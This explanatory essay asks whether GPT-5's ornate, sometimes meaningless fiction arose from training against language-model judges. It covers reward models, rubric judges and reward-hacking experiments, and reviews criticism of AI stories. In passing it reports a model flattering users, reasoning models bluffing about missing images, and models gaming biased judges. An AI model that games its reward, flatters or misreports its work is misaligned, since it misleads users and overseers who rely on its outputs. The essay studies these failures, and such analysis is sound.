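# Ornate but incoherent AI fiction and the claim that it was trained to please AI judges

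## How a model is trained to write fiction when no answer can be checked

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a short story on request. Some critics find these stories ornate but incoherent, full of striking metaphors that mean nothing when read carefully. In August 2025 the Munich researcher Christoph Heilig suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5 writes this way because its training rewarded prose that other language models scored highly. To evaluate this explanation, a reader needs to know how developers train a model to write and how they can score a story when there is no answer key.

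### From text predictor to assistant

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned from an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Given the opening of a story, it writes a likely continuation, but it does not yet reliably do what a user asks. Post-training is the further training that turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) briefly describes how the company does this. The model first learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer uses reward signals to rate them, and an update makes the highly rated responses more likely and the poorly rated ones less likely.

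The reward is the number this rating produces. At this stage, a story's quality can affect the model only through the reward. If two drafts earn the same reward, the update cannot favour the better one, and if the worse draft earns more, the update moves the model toward the worse draft.

In mathematics and programming, the reward score can be trustworthy. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 models on such problems. The model wrote its final answer to a maths problem in a set format, and a fixed rule compared it with the known solution. A compiler and test cases checked its code. An early version, trained only on rewards for correct answers and correct layout, improved its score on an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%.

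Fiction is an unverifiable task, meaning that no program or answer key can check the result. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, describe a spectrum with mathematics and code at one end and creative writing at the other. A prompt has countless valid stories, as Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) put it in *LitBench*, so there is no correct version to compare a draft with. Some constraints, such as word limits, can be checked, but a story can meet them and still be bad. The training method in *RLMR* (2025) combines a score for writing quality with a separate check on such constraints.

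Fein and colleagues cite classic findings in psychology that expert readers agree closely when they rank creative prose and poetry, which suggests that literary quality is not arbitrary. But no panel of expert readers could mark stories as fast as training requires. DeepSeek's early version went through 512 answers per training step for 10,400 steps, or more than five million answers.

### Where the reward for a story can come from

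A developer can get the score used in training from people's ratings, from a reward model trained to predict such ratings, or from a general-purpose language model used as a judge.

Human ratings have biases too. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, with several changes that included an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's early diagnosis was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Similarly, if human raters prefer ornate prose, training on their ratings could teach a model to write it.

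A reward model is a language model altered to output a single number, which serves as a text's score. It is trained on a limited set of human ratings but can then score any number of new texts. Its makers collect pairs of texts in which people preferred one to the other, then adjust the model until the preferred text tends to get the higher score. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that a person prefers text A to text B at $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

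Fein and colleagues fitted reward models to 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where users answer writing prompts, and took the story with more upvotes as the preferred one. The preferred story was also the longer one in 65% of the pairs, and a reward model fitted without correcting for this strongly favoured longer stories. With the correction, the best reward models picked the preferred story in 78% of test pairs, compared with 73% for the strongest general-purpose model the team tried as a judge. Agreement with human readers was much lower on new, machine-written stories. The team had two OpenAI models write stories, ranked them with a reward model, and showed crowd-workers the top and bottom story for each prompt. The workers preferred the higher-ranked story 56.4% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This result is more relevant to training, because the reward model scores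 only machine-written stories there.

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, in which a system had to pick the preferred story out of four. The best existing system did so 66.3% of the time, and the team's own reward model, trained on about 100,000 story pairs, reached 75.0%. Existing reward models also tended to rate AI-written stories above human-written ones. Models also helped produce this test's answer key. Four of them voted on the preferred story, and people then verified the vote, or chose the story themselves where the models disagreed strongly.

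A general-purpose language model can judge stories without being trained on ratings of them. The developer shows it one text and asks for a score, or shows it two and asks which is better. Some developers still train the judge further. Jia and colleagues, at the Chinese company Alibaba, trained theirs on pairs of texts for which they already had a preference. Their judge reads two texts, states the principles that matter for that pair, writes a critique and gives each text a score between 0 and 10. They then used the judge to train the writing model. Each draft earned +1 if the judge scored it higher than another of the model's drafts, chosen at random, and −1 otherwise.

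The developer can also give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the practice to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model gives feedback according to one fixed set of written principles. Later methods use a separate rubric for each prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which every criterion has a weight, the judge answers yes or no to each, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight. A rubric for a story might give a weight of 3 to original imagery and 2 to an ending that follows from the events. A draft that satisfied only the imagery criterion would receive a reward of 0.6.

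In practice these sources mix. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses, but an earlier DeepSeek model, rather than a person, supplied the preferences by comparing each pair four times. A model can therefore absorb an AI judge's taste even if that judge never scores one of its drafts. The judge is usually a post-trained model itself, so earlier training shaped its taste too. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) ask whose taste such a judge applies to creative writing.

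### Reward hacking

Each of these rewards stands in for something the developer cannot measure directly. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A model that hacks its reward earns more reward on new prompts as well as old, so the fault is in the reward measure.

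*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias while true quality stalls or falls. Later tests have measured several biases in real judges, but the arithmetic is easier to see with a made-up one.

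A hypothetical judge adds 0.5 points for every metaphor in a story and takes off 1 point for each meaningless one it detects, but it detects only 20% of those. The writing model's metaphors are meaningless 30% of the time. A careful reader of the same stories adds 0.2 points for each metaphor that works and takes off 1 point for each one that doesn't.

| Invented example: average effect on the score | Judge | Careful reader |
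|---|---|---|
| A metaphor that works | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| A meaningless metaphor | +0.3 | −1 |
| An average metaphor (30% meaningless) | +0.44 | −0.16 |
| Ten average metaphors | +4.4 | −1.6 |

An average metaphor adds 0.5 points to the judge's score, minus the average penalty the judge imposes, 0.3 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.06, for a net gain of 0.44. It changes the reader's score by 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.16. Adding ten metaphors to a story therefore raises the judge's score by 4.4 points and lowers the reader's by 1.6.

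This judge gives higher scores to metaphors that work, but even a meaningless metaphor adds 0.3 points on average, so training still rewards the model for adding meaningless ones. Better detection would not fix this because the bonus is too large. Even if the judge caught every meaningless metaphor, the average one would still add 0.2 points. Extra metaphors benefit the reader only while fewer than one in six are meaningless.

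If a developer used such a judge only once, to grade finished stories, some rankings would be wrong, but the harm would be modest. Training repeats the error and compounds it. In DeepSeek's method, the model writes sixteen answers to each question, and the update depends on how far each answer's reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the spread of rewards within the group, so only relative differences count. Suppose sixteen drafts of a story are equally good, and their scores differ only because the judge gives a bonus for metaphors. A bonus of 0.05 per metaphor then produces exactly the same update as a bonus of 0.5. The next sixteen drafts contain a few more metaphors on average, the most ornate ones again score highest, and the drift can continue for hundreds of steps.

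Wang and colleagues produced the effect on purpose by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, against a judge whose score they had altered. They added 0.5 whenever a response showed one chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed layout. They ran each of these four biases on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, and also tracked the unaltered score. In six of the eight runs, the altered score kept rising while the unaltered one levelled off or fell. On a benchmark of health questions, the model that had learned to praise itself scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after the same training without the planted bias. The other two runs showed no hacking, perhaps because the rewarded feature was too rare in the model's responses for training to find it. The bonus was large on a scale where the experimenters counted anything above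 0.5 as a success, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism better than it shows how small a harmful bias can be. In tests with judges of maths answers, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, could predict which flaw a model would exploit first by multiplying how often the model already produced a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepted it.

Biases that nobody planted have similar effects. Mahmoud and colleagues used a weak judge to train models on medical and scientific questions, then had three stronger models check each criterion that the weak judge newly credited. The share that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. When they trained with a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

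However, using a stronger judge did not fix the rubric's flaws. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the model from before training when they had no rubric. The gains were mostly in completeness and in criteria that check whether something is present, while correctness, concision and relevance declined. The graded texts were not stories, and all the graders were models. Still, "contains original imagery" also checks whether something is present, and a writer can satisfy it by adding more imagery.

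Hacking is a matter of degree, and developers can control it to some extent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) first charted the pattern, using a fixed reward model in place of human judgement. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) restates the finding that true quality at first rises with roughly the square root of the model's distance from its starting point, then stalls or declines beyond some distance. Developers therefore commonly limit how far the model can drift. DeepSeek's method penalises drift, and the company also used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because it had found that more steps could lead to hacking. Training a model against a biased judge therefore does not necessarily ruin its writing.

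### The four links of the claim

Heilig's charge combines four claims: careful readers find the prose incoherent, model judges score it highly, judges of this kind supplied the reward in training, and that reward caused the prose. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any of them can be true while the next is false. Expert readers may call a passage nonsense and a model judge may agree with them. A judge may give nonsense high marks even though its verdicts were never used to train the model that wrote it. A developer may also have used such judges with little effect on style, if the ornament came from the responses that the model first learned to imitate, or from human raters who enjoyed it. Close reading can provide evidence of incoherence, and scoring experiments can show what model judges reward. Confirming where the reward came from requires a company's training records, which outsiders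 can seldom see. The most direct test of cause is to train the same model twice, changing only the reward.

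## The crammed style of early 2025, before GPT-5

Readers were complaining about ornate AI fiction five months before GPT-5 came out. On 11 March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on X a short story by a new, unreleased model that he described as "good at creative writing". He wrote that this was the first time something written by AI had really struck him. His prompt asked for "a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief" (metafiction is fiction that draws attention to its own making). The story was 1,184 words long, according to the news site Daily Dot (2025).

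The narrator is a language model. It begins by listing the instructions it has received, then invents a woman called Mila who has lost a man called Kai. Mila gives the model Kai's texts and emails so that it can answer in his voice. She visits less and less often, then stops. The narrator admits along the way that neither Mila nor Kai ever existed, and towards the end it compares its own loss of memory between sessions with grief.

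### Praise for the lines, complaints about the story

The novelist Jeanette Winterson admired the story in the *Guardian*. She wrote that machines cannot feel but can be "taught what feeling feels like", and she found the story's beauty in its "understanding of its lack of understanding". The journalist Mathew Ingram quoted her approvingly in *Can OpenAI do creative writing?* and also thought the story was pretty good.

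Zvi Mowshowitz's *They Took MY Job?* collected other reactions. The writer Patrick McKenzie called the story the first genuinely moving meditation on grief he had read that wasn't by a human, and thought giants of the genre would envy the sentence "They don't tell you what they take." Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, saw "entropy, cliche, and meaninglessness". Roon, the pseudonymous OpenAI employee who ran the company's creative writing project, defended the story by pointing to its phrases. Roon wrote that a stranger who had called themselves "a democracy of ghosts" on Twitter would have earned a repost and a follow.

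The novelist Lincoln Michel critiqued the story as he would a student's in *MFA vs. LLM*, an essay for his newsletter *Counter Craft*. He liked the premise and one passage, in which the narrator loses associations in an update and forgets that selenium "tastes of rubber bands". He conceded that he might have believed an undergraduate wrote it. But he thought the story didn't develop, because it repeats one idea in new metaphors, gives no hint of why Mila visits less often, and has a late twist that reveals a prompt the narrator already described in the first sentence.

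Michel noticed that people who praised the story nearly always praised single lines. Nobody admired the characters or the setting, and Winterson's article had only one paragraph on what the story contains. He thought the lines were the worst part. In college, he and a friend called flowery sentences that mean nothing "womb of oblivion" lines, which are easy to write because a writer can swap the words around at will. He found the story full of them. One passage combines images of nails and scaffolding, of cutting, dyeing and draping cloth, and of a magic spell. Michel contrasted it with the opening of James Baldwin's "Sonny's Blues", where a block of ice settles in the narrator's belly and Baldwin stays with the ice for the whole passage.

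Justis Mills, who once ran a flash-fiction review, complained instead that the model had made the most obvious choice at every level, from the plot down to the individual word. Mills pointed out that even "humming like a server farm at midnight" is barely a comparison, since the instructions it describes really do run in a server farm. Mills had already seen the same habits in R1, a model DeepSeek released in January 2025. Asked for a piece good enough for *SmokeLong*, a flash-fiction magazine, R1 wrote about a woman whose shadow comes loose and takes the shape of someone she has buried. Mills objected that grief is the most basic theme in the genre and a shadow is the most basic metaphor for it.

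### Two models, one style

The same week, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist examined the likeness between the two models at length in a Tumblr post, *hydrogen jukeboxes*. (In Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, Scott Alexander later credited the post with the only good theory of taste.) DeepSeek had not promoted R1 as a fiction writer, but many people noticed its flashy, apparently literary prose. nostalgebraist was also impressed at first, but then kept finding the same few tricks, which R1 performed "relentlessly, compulsively, to the point of exhaustion".

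nostalgebraist gave R1 the prompt that Altman had used. In the resulting story, which *Advances in AI creative writing* (2025) reprints, an AI called Eleos-7 is writing about its dead creator, Dr Miriam Voss, for the 4,327th time when her voice breaks into the text and asks why it keeps killing her. nostalgebraist thought this not very good either, though less annoying than OpenAI's story. The bigger surprise was how similar the two felt, in a style that did not quite resemble any human author's. Some of the overlap is easy to point to.

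| | OpenAI's model | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening images | Constraints "humming like a server farm at midnight", then a blinking cursor | "the hum of servers and the flicker of a cursor" |
| The cursor | "the small anxious pulse of a heart at rest" | "The cursor pulses like a heartbeat" |
| The human character | Mila, whom the narrator invents | Miriam, whom the AI rewrites |
| Last image | "a machine-shaped hand" waving goodbye | Miriam's hands, which are now typing |

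The prompt explains part of this, because a story about AI is likely to have servers in it. The data company Scale AI gave the same prompt to several leading models and warned that they fall back on common paths without more complex instructions. But the prompt doesn't mention hearts or hands, and nostalgebraist compiled a long list of tics that the two models shared, with many examples of each.

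### Eyeball kicks

nostalgebraist's name for the central trick is the eyeball kick, a phrase that joins two unlike things for instant effect. The term and the post's title both go back to Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* (1956). In the text that Wannaskan Almanac (2020) reprints, people sit in a desolate bar listening to the crack of doom on "the hydrogen jukebox", and a few lines later they are trading "anecdotes and eyeball kicks and shocks of hospitals".

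Ginsberg was working from a theory that an essay in Beatdom, a journal about the Beat writers, traces to Cézanne and haiku. Cézanne created depth by setting one plane of colour against another, and haiku puts two images side by side for the reader to connect. In "funky jukebox", the adjective is one that people expect, so the reader has nothing to connect. "Hydrogen" is unexpected, but a reader in 1956 could make sense of it by thinking of the hydrogen bomb, and the crack of doom coming out of the machine confirms that reading.

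Science fiction writers later took up the term. Shiner and Sterling, in *Turkey City Lexicon*, a glossary for writing workshops that first appeared in 1988, credit it to the novelist Rudy Rucker and define it as vivid, telling detail that creates a swarm of visual images. They also say that one ideal of cyberpunk was a "crammed prose" full of eyeball kicks. The term was therefore praise at first, for a technique that writers used for particular purposes. The glossary also criticizes "pushbutton words", such as "dream", "song" and "tears", which set off a shallow emotional response without engaging the intellect.

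The two models' eyeball kicks often pair something abstract with something concrete. Mila's grief, for example, is supposed to fit in the palm of a hand. In another R1 story, which Mills quoted, a jar of a man's laughter shatters and the sound pools on the floor like amber. Mills described the recipe as a sensory detail paired with a concept.

Personification is also common. In R1's story about Miriam, a syntax error "blooms", the cursor "convulses" and the computer system rebels. After the jar of laughter breaks, a toaster giggles.

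The models also reuse a small set of favourite words. Coagulopath, a commenter on Mills's critique whom nostalgebraist quoted on R1, listed shadow, echo, whisper, void, heartbeat, pulse, river and flower. The commenter pictured the model spinning a Rolodex of 20 to 30 generic images and picking one at random. OpenAI's story has two echoes, a pulse and the ghosts.

A phrase of this kind doesn't depend on who the characters are or what happened a page earlier, so a model can put one almost anywhere, and a short story has room for dozens. Ginsberg's poem is dense with them too, but a short story usually also has to let readers follow its characters through events.

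Not all AI fiction of the time read like this. Another commenter on Mills's critique shared a story by Claude 3.6, a different company's model. Prompted to write in the style of Donald Barthelme, the model produced a deadpan account of pigeons founding a civilisation on the roofs of New York. Mills called it a favourite among AI stories but wished it would try less hard.

### Repetitive prose and incoherent prose

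Coagulopath's full list has seven points. R1 has a clean, readable style and occasionally a good idea, but it relies on cliché and carelessly uses words that seem chosen because they are pretty. Its stories move far too fast, with every line of dialogue advancing the plot, and so become boring. Its tone never varies. It also repeats the same devices across stories, such as an italicised last word or "not thing x, but thing y", so a reader who has seen ten samples can recognise the style on sight. Coagulopath nonetheless rated R1 the best model for creative writing so far.

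Only the point about carelessness is a complaint that R1 writes things that make no sense, and nostalgebraist left it out when quoting the list. The criticism in *hydrogen jukeboxes* is mostly about repetition rather than incoherence. A meaningful phrase can become tiresome when it is repeated across many stories, though someone who reads only one may never notice. Readers can spot an incoherent phrase the first time they see it, if they stop to think about it.

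The two faults may also have different causes. *Generative AI mode collapse*, by the independent writer Gwern, describes how models lose variety after training on preferences, which is called mode collapse. A rater scores each story by itself and doesn't penalize it for resembling earlier ones, so a formula that reliably does a little better than average can crowd out the rest. This would happen with a good formula as well as a bad one. Mode collapse therefore explains why a model keeps using a certain kind of metaphor, but not why the metaphors don't make sense, if they don't.

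Each phrase has to be judged separately. "A democracy of ghosts" makes sense in context. The narrator has just told Mila that grief "becomes part of your skin", and explains that it said so because a hundred thousand voices agreed. The phrase means that the model's answer is a kind of majority vote among everyone who has written about grief, many of them dead. But it isn't original. As Michel pointed out, a character in Nabokov's *Pnin* believes in "a democracy of ghosts".

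The comparison of a blinking cursor to "the small anxious pulse of a heart at rest" works less well. The rhythm of a cursor does resemble a pulse, and both go on while nothing else is happening. But a heart at rest isn't anxious, and Michel asked which of the two the reader is meant to imagine. Either "anxious" or "at rest" would have worked alone, but together they add feeling while leaving the reader without a clear picture.

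In R1's story, Miriam's eyes are "the color of a 404 page", the error page shown when a web address leads nowhere. The association with absence suits a dead woman, but the phrase doesn't tell the reader what her eyes look like, because such pages have no particular colour. The plot might excuse this, since the sentence appears as an error in the text that Eleos is writing. The story about the shadow has no such excuse. Its heroine had buried the shadow's shape six months earlier and "shoveled dirt over its echo". Nobody can shovel dirt over an echo, Coagulopath objected, and the timing is also wrong, because an echo comes after the event that causes it.

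Careful readers can disagree about such lines. Gwern thought that Mills had judged R1 unfairly by giving it a simple prompt and no chance to plan or revise. Gwern therefore had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, study some published flash fiction, brainstorm twenty ideas, and then draft and revise a story. It wrote about a gardener who buries other people's haunted keepsakes. Mills disliked this story just as much, and said that a sentence in which the townsfolk trust the gardener's silence, "or maybe just the earth's endless hunger", lacked even a base layer of meaning. Gwern replied that even if the gardener gossiped, the earth would have hidden or destroyed the evidence. Mills accepted that this made sense and said that the remaining objection was purely aesthetic. Readers who are tired of a style may therefore be too quick to call it nonsense. Generous readers may also find a meaning that the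 words barely support, as Michel suspected the story's admirers of doing. Michel predicted that they would give conflicting meanings for the same line.

### A guess about human approval

nostalgebraist doubted that OpenAI had stolen anything from DeepSeek, and offered a guess instead: convergent evolution, the process by which unrelated species come to look alike because they face similar pressures. Perhaps, nostalgebraist wrote, this style is simply what results from optimising for "human judgments of 'literary quality'" in a generic, obvious and naive way. There was a precedent in reasoning. R1 had developed some of the same quirks as OpenAI's earlier model o1, such as writing "wait" in the middle of a train of thought and then switching to a new idea.

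The judges in this explanation are people, whereas Heilig would later attribute GPT-5's prose to model judges. Coagulopath also thought that R1's fiction was mainly reward hacking and blamed human approval, because most people can't tell real skill from the appearance of it and click the positive feedback button anyway. Coagulopath suspected, too, that OpenAI had reused DeepSeek's published training recipe, which would explain the similarity without any convergence.

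Human approval could plausibly produce this style. Nostalgebraist says R1's tricks are impressive the first time, and a rater who sees only a few stories has little chance to tire of them. The reception of Altman's story also shows that single phrases won over intelligent people, including the head of the project that produced it. But Roon's taste doesn't show how the model was trained, and the guess fits poorly with DeepSeek's use of an earlier model, rather than people, to supply preferences for R1's training. If that earlier model had itself absorbed human taste, human and AI judges would share the responsibility. The repetition doesn't show which kind of judge was responsible, because a model that scores one story at a time is as unlikely as a person to detect that the same trick appears in a thousand others.

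nostalgebraist did consult some model judges, half in fun, because people who follow AI news tend to distrust human distaste for AI writing and to be impressed by models. Asked whether R1's story was better or worse than OpenAI's, various language models mostly agreed with nostalgebraist that it was better. That counts against a simple picture in which models have no taste and reward whatever glitters most. It is slight evidence, since nostalgebraist gave no tally and there was only one pair of stories. Human readers didn't all agree on the ranking either: Mowshowitz thought that R1's attempt at the prompt was clearly worse on most levels.

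A judge can also rank two stories sensibly and still overrate both. Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model whose verdict Mowshowitz reprinted, called OpenAI's story "a brilliant, self-aware meditation" and found its line about grief tasting like "salt on every tongue" particularly haunting. But inflating every draft's score equally has no effect on training that uses only relative scores, as DeepSeek's does. In nostalgebraist's small trial, which compared two stories in much the same style, most of the models chose the one that a critical human reader had found less annoying.

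## Heilig's reading of GPT-5's fiction, August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and advertised it as a better writer. In *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the company named writing, coding and health as three of the most common uses of ChatGPT and promised improvements in each. It said GPT-5 could turn rough ideas into "compelling, resonant writing with literary depth and rhythm" and was more reliable with forms such as unrhymed iambic pentameter and free verse.

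OpenAI supported its claims about GPT-5's mathematics, coding and health abilities with test scores, such as 94.6% on an American mathematics competition and 74.9% on a benchmark of real programming tasks. For literary writing, it showed samples of GPT-5's work beside GPT-4o's and left readers to compare them.

Heilig, a New Testament scholar at the University of Munich who studies how narratives work, had the newly released GPT-5 write stories in German and published his findings on his blog later that month. The stories were fluent and sounded literary, but he found that some of the metaphors meant nothing. His examples are given here in English translation.

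### Counting a language's teeth

In one of Heilig's examples, the narrator adjusts a pop filter as if wanting to politely count "the German language's teeth". A pop filter is a mesh screen between a speaker's mouth and a microphone. It softens the bursts of air from sounds such as p and b, which would otherwise cause thumps in the recording.

A generous reader can connect the words. The filter stands close to the mouth, roughly where a dentist would work. Speakers form several consonants with their teeth, and German has a reputation for hard consonants, so the language's "teeth" could be its consonants. Counting teeth also suggests an inspection, since buyers used to judge a horse's age by its teeth. Together, these associations suggest a fussy person who checks the German language over before using it, with a dentist's professional courtesy. That would be a decent joke in a comic story.

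But the reader has to build that joke with little help from the sentence. "As if" compares moving a screen to counting teeth, and the two actions don't look or feel alike. Counting teeth requires a clear view into an open mouth, which a screen would block. The only mouth near the filter is presumably the narrator's own, and the sounds the filter is meant to soften, p and b, come from the lips, not the teeth. "Politely" adds an attitude with no hint of why the narrator would feel it.

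If the narrator had adjusted the pop filter as if straightening a tie, the reader would have learned something about the narrator's mood. Both actions are small, fiddly hand movements just below the face, and people straighten their ties when they are nervous about making an impression. GPT-5's version is much more surprising, and each of its words has some connection with speech or mouths, but a reader who works out those connections still won't know what the narrator is feeling.

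### A dress without buttons

Heilig's other example is a definition: "'In a moment' is a dress without buttons." The inner quotation marks show that the sentence is about the phrase people say when they are keeping someone waiting.

One reading is that a promise of "in a moment" commits to no particular time, so it has nothing to hold it, like a garment without buttons. Another is that "in a moment" is easy to say, just as a dress without buttons is quick to put on. Both are reasonable, but they conflict, because the missing buttons are a defect in the first and a convenience in the second. Michel had predicted conflicts of this kind among the admirers of OpenAI's March story.

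The first reading fits the situation better, but "dress" is the wrong noun, because many dresses have a zip or go on over the head and don't need buttons. Replacing "dress" with "coat" would have made it a good metaphor, since a coat without buttons flaps open and its owner can't fasten it.

The sound of the German may explain the choice of "dress". "In a moment" is often *gleich* in German, and "dress" is *Kleid*, which has the same vowel and begins almost the same way. If GPT-5 used these words, the original had an echo that the translation loses, and the line would be better in German than in English. Poets also choose words for their sound, but the echo would explain only why the garment is a dress, not what the buttons stand for.

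Michel describes "womb of oblivion" lines as ones in which a writer can swap the words around at will, which suggests another check. "'In a moment' is a house without stairs" and "'Tomorrow' is a dress without buttons" both sound about as profound as the original. If replacing the main words makes no difference to what readers understand, those words weren't contributing much meaning. The word "tie" can't be replaced as freely, because readers would find it odd if the narrator adjusted the pop filter as if straightening a ladder.

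### Verdicts from other models

Heilig also had language models judge this kind of writing. Anthropic's Claude took GPT-5's prose for literature.

Praise alone is weak evidence that such judges could push training towards this prose, because a judge might praise every draft equally. The evidence would be stronger if a judge scored a meaningless draft higher than a sensible one.

An experiment that Heilig published in August came closer to testing for this. He gave GPT test phrases of his own, an approach he developed into a controlled test in March 2026, when he found that GPT models consistently rated nonsense higher, according to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026). A defender of GPT-5's dress without buttons can always say that critics have missed its point, but if the experimenter wrote a phrase to have no point, any point a judge finds in it must come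 from the judge.

*ChatGPT gives high rank to meaningless sentences sparking academic concern*, in The News, reported that Heilig later noticed GPT had begun to call some of the August phrases a "literary experiment". This suggested to him that someone at OpenAI had seen his post and changed the chatbot to recognise them. The model could also have picked up the phrases without any deliberate change, through a web search or newer training data. Either way, the phrases no longer worked as a test once models could recognise them, so anyone repeating the experiment on later models would need new ones.

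### The inference about training

Heilig concluded that GPT-5 had been "optimized to produce text that other LLMs [large language models] will evaluate highly" rather than text that people would find coherent. In Heilig's view, the AI judges used in its training could not reliably tell a meaningful metaphor from one that only sounded meaningful, and other models rate the result highly because they have the same weakness.

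This explanation is appealing because it accounts for both why a leading model wrote nonsense and why another leading model rated it highly. It also fits what DeepSeek disclosed about R1, which wrote in a similar style and was trained on preferences that came partly from an earlier model's judgments. But Heilig observed only the first two of the four links and inferred the other two.

| Link | Heilig's basis for it in August 2025 |
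|---|---|
| Careful readers find the prose incoherent | His own close reading |
| Model judges score it highly | Claude's verdicts, and GPT's verdicts on his test phrases |
| Such judges supplied the training reward | Inference from the first two links |
| That reward caused the prose | Inference from the first two links |

A footnote in OpenAI's launch announcement makes the third link more plausible but doesn't establish it. The company wrote that GPT-4o, the default grader for a benchmark called MultiChallenge, frequently mis-scored responses, and that replacing it with a reasoning model made the grading significantly more accurate on the samples OpenAI had inspected. OpenAI therefore used models as judges around the time of GPT-5 and knew that they made mistakes. But the footnote is about testing finished models, and it doesn't show how they were rewarded during training, for fiction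 or anything else.

OpenAI also acknowledged that reasoning models may learn to lie about completing a task because this earns a high reward in training. To measure the problem, it removed the images from a benchmark of questions about images. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Any description of a missing image must be invented, but no such simple check exists for a metaphor. A developer could therefore reduce bluffing on image questions without noticing that a model had begun to bluff in its fiction.

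Claude's approval supports the fourth link less than it may seem to. Claude is a competitor's product and is unlikely to have scored GPT-5's drafts. If GPT-5 had learned to exploit weaknesses peculiar to one OpenAI judge, an Anthropic model might not share them. Claude's praise suggests that models from different companies favor this style, which has more than one possible explanation. The companies' AI judges may all have the same blind spot, as Heilig's account requires. Human raters at both companies may also have liked ornate prose, in which case GPT-5 would have learned from people to write it and Claude would have learned from people to rate it highly.

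Heilig would have seen the same thing under either possibility, so his observations don't show which is true. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, commented on the later experiment for The News. He agreed that this could short-circuit an AI's judgement but wasn't sure that humans were very different.

Heilig was right to look to training for an explanation, since small incentives there can affect something as specific as a model's choice of metaphor. In 2026, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* attributed its models' increasing use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors to such incentives. This is a precedent for the kind of cause Heilig proposed, but it doesn't show who or what judged GPT-5's fiction during training.

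### Selection, labels and settings

Heilig's two sentences show that GPT-5 can write nonsense, but not how often it does. He chose them because they were bad, just as OpenAI presumably chose its samples because they were good. To estimate a rate, someone would have to fix the prompts in advance, collect every story, and have readers mark whether each metaphor works. The rate matters to the claim that GPT-5 was trained to please AI judges, because any writer who takes risks can be expected to produce an occasional failed metaphor, and only a high rate calls for a special explanation.

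Heilig also knew that a machine had written the text, which can prejudice a reader. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) examines this bias in people and models evaluating literary style. The risk is greatest for general verdicts, such as a score out of ten. A specific complaint is easier to check, because another reader can look at the same words and try to answer it. Gwern did this in March for the earth's "endless hunger", and Mills conceded the point about meaning. Readers can also see that a pop filter would get in a dentist's way without relying on Heilig's impartiality. Still, judgments from several expert readers who didn't know where the texts came from would be better evidence than Heilig's alone.

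The conditions under which GPT-5 wrote are harder to rule out as a cause of the incoherence. Heilig's examples came from German fiction, and a model might write less coherently in German than in English, or its wording might rely on sound effects that are lost in translation. The request also matters. *GPT-5 It Just Does Stuff*, in Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, includes a paragraph that GPT-5 wrote under severe constraints. The first words of its sentences spell out "This is a Big Deal", each sentence is exactly one word longer than the last, and most words within a sentence start with the same letter. Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, found it coherent, with an interesting sense of style.

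GPT-5 could therefore plan a paragraph and control its words in detail. But a program could check nearly everything that made this paragraph impressive, including the initial letters and word counts. It was also a short display piece with no characters or events to keep track of. A model could write it well and still fail at fiction. That contrast is roughly what one would expect if training had improved GPT-5 most where rewards were reliable.

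It is also often unclear which GPT-5 someone was using. The name covered a fast model, a slower reasoning model and smaller versions of each, and in ChatGPT an automatic router chose between them based on the conversation. Mollick complained that a user who asked for "GPT-5" might get one of the best available models or one of the worst, and could even be switched mid-conversation. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, reposted the remark two days after the launch. On one independent ranking, GPT-5 ranked first at its highest reasoning setting but below the older GPT-4.1 at its lowest.

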